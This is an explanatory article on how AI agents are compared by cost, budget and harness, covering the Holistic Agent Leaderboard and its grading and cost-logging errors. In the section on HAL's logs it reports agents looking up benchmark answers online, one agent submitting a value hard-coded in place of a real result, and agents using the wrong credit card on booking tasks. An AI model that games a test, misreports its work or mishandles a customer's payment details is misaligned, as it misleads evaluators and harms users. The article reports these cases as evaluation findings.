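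The demand for cost-controlled comparison began with *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, first released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. The paper argues that accuracy alone can't identify a better agent, because developers can often raise it just by letting the agent retry. The accuracy of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

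Kapoor and colleagues re-tested three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with three simple methods. The first asked the same model up to five times, stopping when the code passed the example tests supplied with the problem. The second, called warming, did the same but made the model's output more random with each attempt. The third started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure.

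Warming was about as accurate as the best published agents. Of those agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Simple retrying therefore roughly matched the high scores that many researchers had credited to planning, debugging or reflecting on mistakes. HumanEval favours retrying because its problems come with tests and checking an answer costs almost nothing. According to the paper, the more elaborate methods may help on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

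The paper presents its results as a frontier, or Pareto curve. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. A and B are both on it, since A is more accurate and B is cheaper. A mixture of agents can also keep an agent off the frontier. Suppose agent C costs $0.70 and fixes 35% of bugs. Neither A nor B beats C on both measures, but sending half the bugs to A and half to B fixes 37.5% for the same average cost.

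Developers can also spend money in advance to make an agent cheaper to run. Kapoor and colleagues tuned the prompts of agents that search for the documents needed to answer a question, aiming for both low cost and high accuracy. This cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B at similar accuracy. The savings exceeded the cost of tuning after 1,350 tasks.

A frontier doesn't show which of A and B to buy, which is reasonable because that depends on what a repair is worth to the buyer. It also doesn't show whether the two agents solve the same tasks. Suppose the company tries B first, checks the result for free and sends the failures to A. This costs $0.40 + 0.75 × $1.00 = $1.15 per bug. If the agents succeed independently of each other, the combination fixes 62.5% of bugs. If A always fixes the same half of the bugs and B fixes only some of those, the combination fixes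 50%, the same as A alone, and costs 15 cents more per bug.

### Success at a fixed budget

A budget curve shows the share of tasks an agent solves at each per-task budget. The table gives three points on the curves for A and the two versions of B, plus one at a budget too small for A to make a single attempt. It assumes that each agent retries until it succeeds or reaches the budget, and that checking is free.

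| Budget per task | A (50% chance on any bug) | B (25% chance on any bug) | B (always the same 25% of bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| $1.00 | 50% | 44% | 25% |
| $2.00 | 75% | 76% | 25% |
| $4.00 | 94% | 94% | 25% |

The two versions of B look identical at 40 cents but very different at $2.00, so the 40-cent point on the frontier alone would not have distinguished them. The ranking of agents can also change with the budget. SLA trailed its competitors at 175 million tokens but led them at 700 million.

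An evaluator can draw a budget curve from ordinary runs by noting how much the agent had spent when it succeeded. This can underestimate an agent that is told its budget, because with only 40 cents left it might skip some tests and submit early. The curve also stops at the largest budget tested, and its shape depends on the unit. A token limit counts a cheap cached token the same as an expensive output token, while a dollar limit buys a different number of tokens whenever the provider changes its prices.

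### Dividing the credit between model and harness

If A beats B, the credit could belong to its model, its harness or both. Suppose an evaluator tests two models in two harnesses and gets these success rates:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Model 2 | 45% | 65% | 55% |
| Average | 52.5% | 57.5% | 55% |

Neither model is better in general. Model 1 leads by 15 points in harness X but trails by 15 in harness Y, so an evaluator who used only one harness would get a ranking that depended on that choice. A leaderboard that listed model 1 in X and model 2 in Y would show a five-point lead for model 2, and readers couldn't tell how much of it came from the model and how much from the harness.

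Testing every model in every harness, called a crossed design, lets the evaluator separate the sources of variation in scores. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, divides this variation into the average effect of the model, the average effect of the harness, the interaction between the two, and variation between repeated runs. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model and harness perform together than their average effects would predict. In the example, the model accounts for none of the variance among the four scores, the harness for 10% and the interaction for 90%.

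*MedicalHarness* defines the harness's share as the harness's own effect plus its interaction with the model, which would be 100% here. The model's share, defined the same way, would be 90%. The shares add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction, just as a failure that requires two errors is attributed to both.

A crossed design can't predict results in a harness that nobody tested. It also treats each harness as a single thing, although X and Y may differ in prompts, tools and retry rules. If model 2's developer trained it in harness Y, the test would show that the pair works well together, but not that Y is well designed. The shares also depend on what the evaluator includes. Adding a very weak model would raise the share attributed to the model even though the harnesses hadn't changed.

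Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and estimated that the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the harness for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data couldn't separate the effects of most models from those of their harnesses.

Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, while the harness accounted for 14% and the pairing of the two for 5%. Because there were only ten models and ten harnesses, the harness's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. A second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, gave a similar split, with 88% for the model, 8% for the harness and 4% for the pairing.

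Reversals like the one in the example occurred in only 2 of the 15 comparisons where two models had both run in the same two harnesses, and the gaps were small. Some combinations of model and harness still did unusually well or badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a harness from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, compared with 38–39% in two others. The full set of runs also spans three years of rapid progress, which probably makes the model's share larger than it would be for a buyer choosing between two current models.

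A factor that explains only a small share of the variance can still have large effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how safely six models behaved with each of four harnesses on each of four benchmarks, producing 60,112 results. The harness's average effect was negligible, but it changed one model's score on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 percentage points. The shares of variance are small partly because the study measured variance among individual yes-or-no results, which differ greatly even within one harness. If two harnesses score 45% and 55%, that ten-point gap accounts for only 1% of the variance in individual results.

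### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares agents by model, harness (the surrounding software), benchmark and cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. They covered nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service, and nine models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Opus 4.1 because running Opus would have cost an estimated $20,000.

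Higher spending rarely produced the best result. The most expensive run was on the frontier of cost and accuracy on only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, on seven benchmarks, but an agent can be on the frontier without being the most accurate. Kapoor and colleagues include the option of using no agent, with zero cost and zero accuracy, so the least expensive agent on their frontier is always the one with the lowest cost per success.

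Measuring cost in tokens instead of dollars changed the frontier. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier for only one, because its tokens were expensive. Prices can also change quickly. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release.

In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy was equal or lower with more reasoning. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. If extra reasoning made no difference, accuracy would fall in about half of the comparisons by chance and tie in a few, so 21 would be unsurprising. The extra reasoning didn't reliably help these agents, but the count doesn't show that it harmed them. For the Claude models, the high setting allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

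On a more recent leaderboard from the data company Snorkel AI, extra reasoning appeared to bring a small gain at a high price. In a test of code quality, GPT-6 Astra solved 31.6% of checkpoints with reasoning set to extra-high, for $3.87 each, and 29.1% with it set to medium, for $1.33. The two runs also used different versions of the harness, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

In HAL's results on Online Mind2Web, the better harness depended on the model. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Harnesses built for one benchmark were more accurate than HAL's general-purpose harness, the Generalist, in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The Generalist cost less in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

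Kapoor and colleagues cite two agents on Online Mind2Web as evidence that harnesses affect cost. GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, and their accuracy differed by only two points. Because both the model and the harness changed, this pair can't show how much of the ninefold difference in cost came from the harness.

### What HAL's logs revealed

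Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for possible problems. In eight cases, agents had found the benchmark's answers online. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 finding an answer on the benchmark's own web page. DeepSeek V3, asked to reproduce a paper's results, failed to render a file and answered with a value it had written into the code.

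Some agents used the wrong credit card on flight-booking tasks. On web benchmarks, an agent that leaks a customer's card details scores zero, the same as one that declines to answer. The two failures also count the same in cost per success and on the frontier, although the leak could cost the customer far more than the run itself cost.

The logs also contained evidence of causes outside the model. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. One harness for TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service test, included benchmark questions in its worked examples. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results.

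Agents that corrected an error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. This correlation may arise partly because easy tasks give an agent more opportunity to recover. Measuring how much the corrections helped would require replaying runs with and without them.

### From 42% to "solved" in about a week

The website of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* now lists 26,597 runs. Its team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, and the newest models on the front page date from late 2025. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, changes places with another model in the rankings when the harness changes.

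The table combines data from HAL's front page and its pages for Claude Code (Anthropic's coding harness) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The scores are consistent with a test of 45 tasks, so we can calculate the cost per success.

| Harness on CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% ($17.93 per success) | 42.2% ($8.89 per success) |
| Claude Code | 42.2% ($17.46 per success) | 77.8% ($2.49 per success) |

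The newer model solved four fewer tasks than the older one in CORE-Agent, the harness built for this benchmark, but 16 more in Claude Code. The four-task difference could be chance. According to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the costs exclude discounts for cached tokens, so the actual bills may have been lower.

HAL's developers first published a result for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, from which readers would have concluded that the model failed most of CORE-Bench's tasks. According to their post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini contacted them within about a week with the Claude Code result. The developers also found grading errors, and manual grading raised the model's score in Claude Code from 77.8% to 95.5%. They declared the benchmark solved.

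### Errors in the measuring software

Grading errors also affected HAL's comparison of harnesses. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated HAL's results from its published logs. On TAU-bench Airline, the grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. The Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending, so the grader ran on only 51% of its conversations and the rest counted as failures. The grader ran on 98% of the conversations from a harness built for the benchmark.

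The Generalist had trailed by 13 points on the 41 tasks that involved looking up or changing a booking, but the two harnesses tied when Liu graded every conversation by the same rule. Much of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that the benchmark passes whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged. But it also improved from 28% to 33% on tasks that required a change, because it had made the right change in 23 ungraded conversations. This benchmark therefore no longer provides evidence that a general-purpose harness lowers accuracy, though HAL's results on the other two benchmarks still suggest that it does.

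The cost column also had errors, because the logging software recorded some calls to a model twice and HAL added up both records. Of the 134 runs Liu could check, 70 were listed at exactly double their true cost and 46 were correct. HAL listed one run of 50 airline tasks at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some agents, it could change which ones appeared on the frontier. If the $40,000 total came from the same calculation, it and the average of $1.84 a run are also too high.

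The logs also contained errors. To check an agent's work, the TAU-bench grader carries out the correct actions, and HAL's software recorded these as the agent's own. The grader's actions appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the log showed the complete correct sequence. Anyone using these records to assign credit could credit the agent with the grader's steps.

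HAL's maintainers confirmed all three errors and added warnings to the site in October 2026, but by early November they hadn't recalculated the costs. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of runs they graded, calculate costs from one record of each call, label who took each recorded action and state which version of the grading software they used.

### Cutting costs by changing only the harness

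A more controlled way to measure a harness's effect is to replace it and keep everything else fixed. In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 22 office tasks in both an older harness and a new one. With the new harness, cost per task fell by 41%, from about 21 cents to 12, and token use fell by 38%. The average completion score, as judged by language models, rose from 0.78 to 0.81. Ali and colleagues treat this as no change because 22 tasks are too few to establish such a small difference.

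Quality held up on average, but not for every model or task. Palmyra X6's average score across eight kinds of task rose from 0.79 to 0.87, while Qwen 3.6's fell from 0.71 to 0.68. Qwen's score fell most on tasks that used external tools, from 0.65 to 0.50.

The cost of the most expensive task, which involved multi-step research, fell from 61 cents to 33, but the agent's score also fell, from 0.80 to 0.60. If those scores were success rates, the cost per success would have dropped from 76 cents to 55. A buyer who looked only at cost per success would call this an improvement, even though the agent did the research worse.

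The size of the saving is also uncertain. The researchers work for Writer, which makes both the new harness and Palmyra X6, and they ran the older harness only once. They calculated costs at the full input price, so the 41% doesn't include the effect of caching, which the paper describes as the most important way the harness affects cost.

The token counts also look too low. The older harness sent a 49-kilobyte prompt at every step, or about 12,000 tokens at four characters per token. The paper reports an average of 14,200 tokens per task, which would cover little more than one step, so some calls may be missing from the count. Even if the saving is accurate, the new harness changed the prompts, the tools and the handling of old text together, so the experiment can't show which change produced it.

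### One common harness or the best harness for each model

Evaluators disagree about what to standardise. Some run every model in a common harness, which removes one difference between the models and lets other researchers repeat the test. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that only two of their nine benchmarks had results for four or more of their models in the same harness.

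Bulut's results suggest that the choice of harness usually doesn't change the ranking of models much. Estimates of the models' abilities from many harnesses correlated at 0.95 with their abilities in a single reference harness.

Even a common harness can suit some models better than others. CORE-Agent gave every model the same tools and instructions, but its results greatly understated what Opus 4.5 could do. Harnesses written for one generation of models may limit how well the next generation performs.

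The other approach is to run each model in the harness that suits it best, which is often its developer's own. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks, does this for many of the models it tests. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% of the tasks in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. The difference is a single task, but Opus 5.5 generated 21.5 million output tokens and Astra 5.1 million. These results are useful to a customer who would buy those exact combinations, but they don't show whether the model, the harness or the reasoning setting caused the fourfold difference in output.

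"Best" is also hard to define, because it depends on how much effort developers have put into tuning each harness. A model from a company with a large engineering team may score higher than an equally capable model from a company with a smaller team. Harnesses also change often. Snorkel AI's code-quality leaderboard lists each harness's version number, so readers can at least see when two results come from different software.

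The right test setup depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to know whether models are improving should run them all in the same harness, then repeat the test in a second harness to check that the ranking holds. A company that wants its invoice bugs fixed should test the exact model and harness it plans to use.

Published results for other combinations of model and harness are only a rough guide to how a new combination will score. Bulut predicted the scores of 36 pairs whose model and harness had each appeared in other runs, but never together. The predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, and using the average score of the model's other runs did about as well. That error is larger than the 3.3-point spread among the top four agents on *Agents' Last Exam*.
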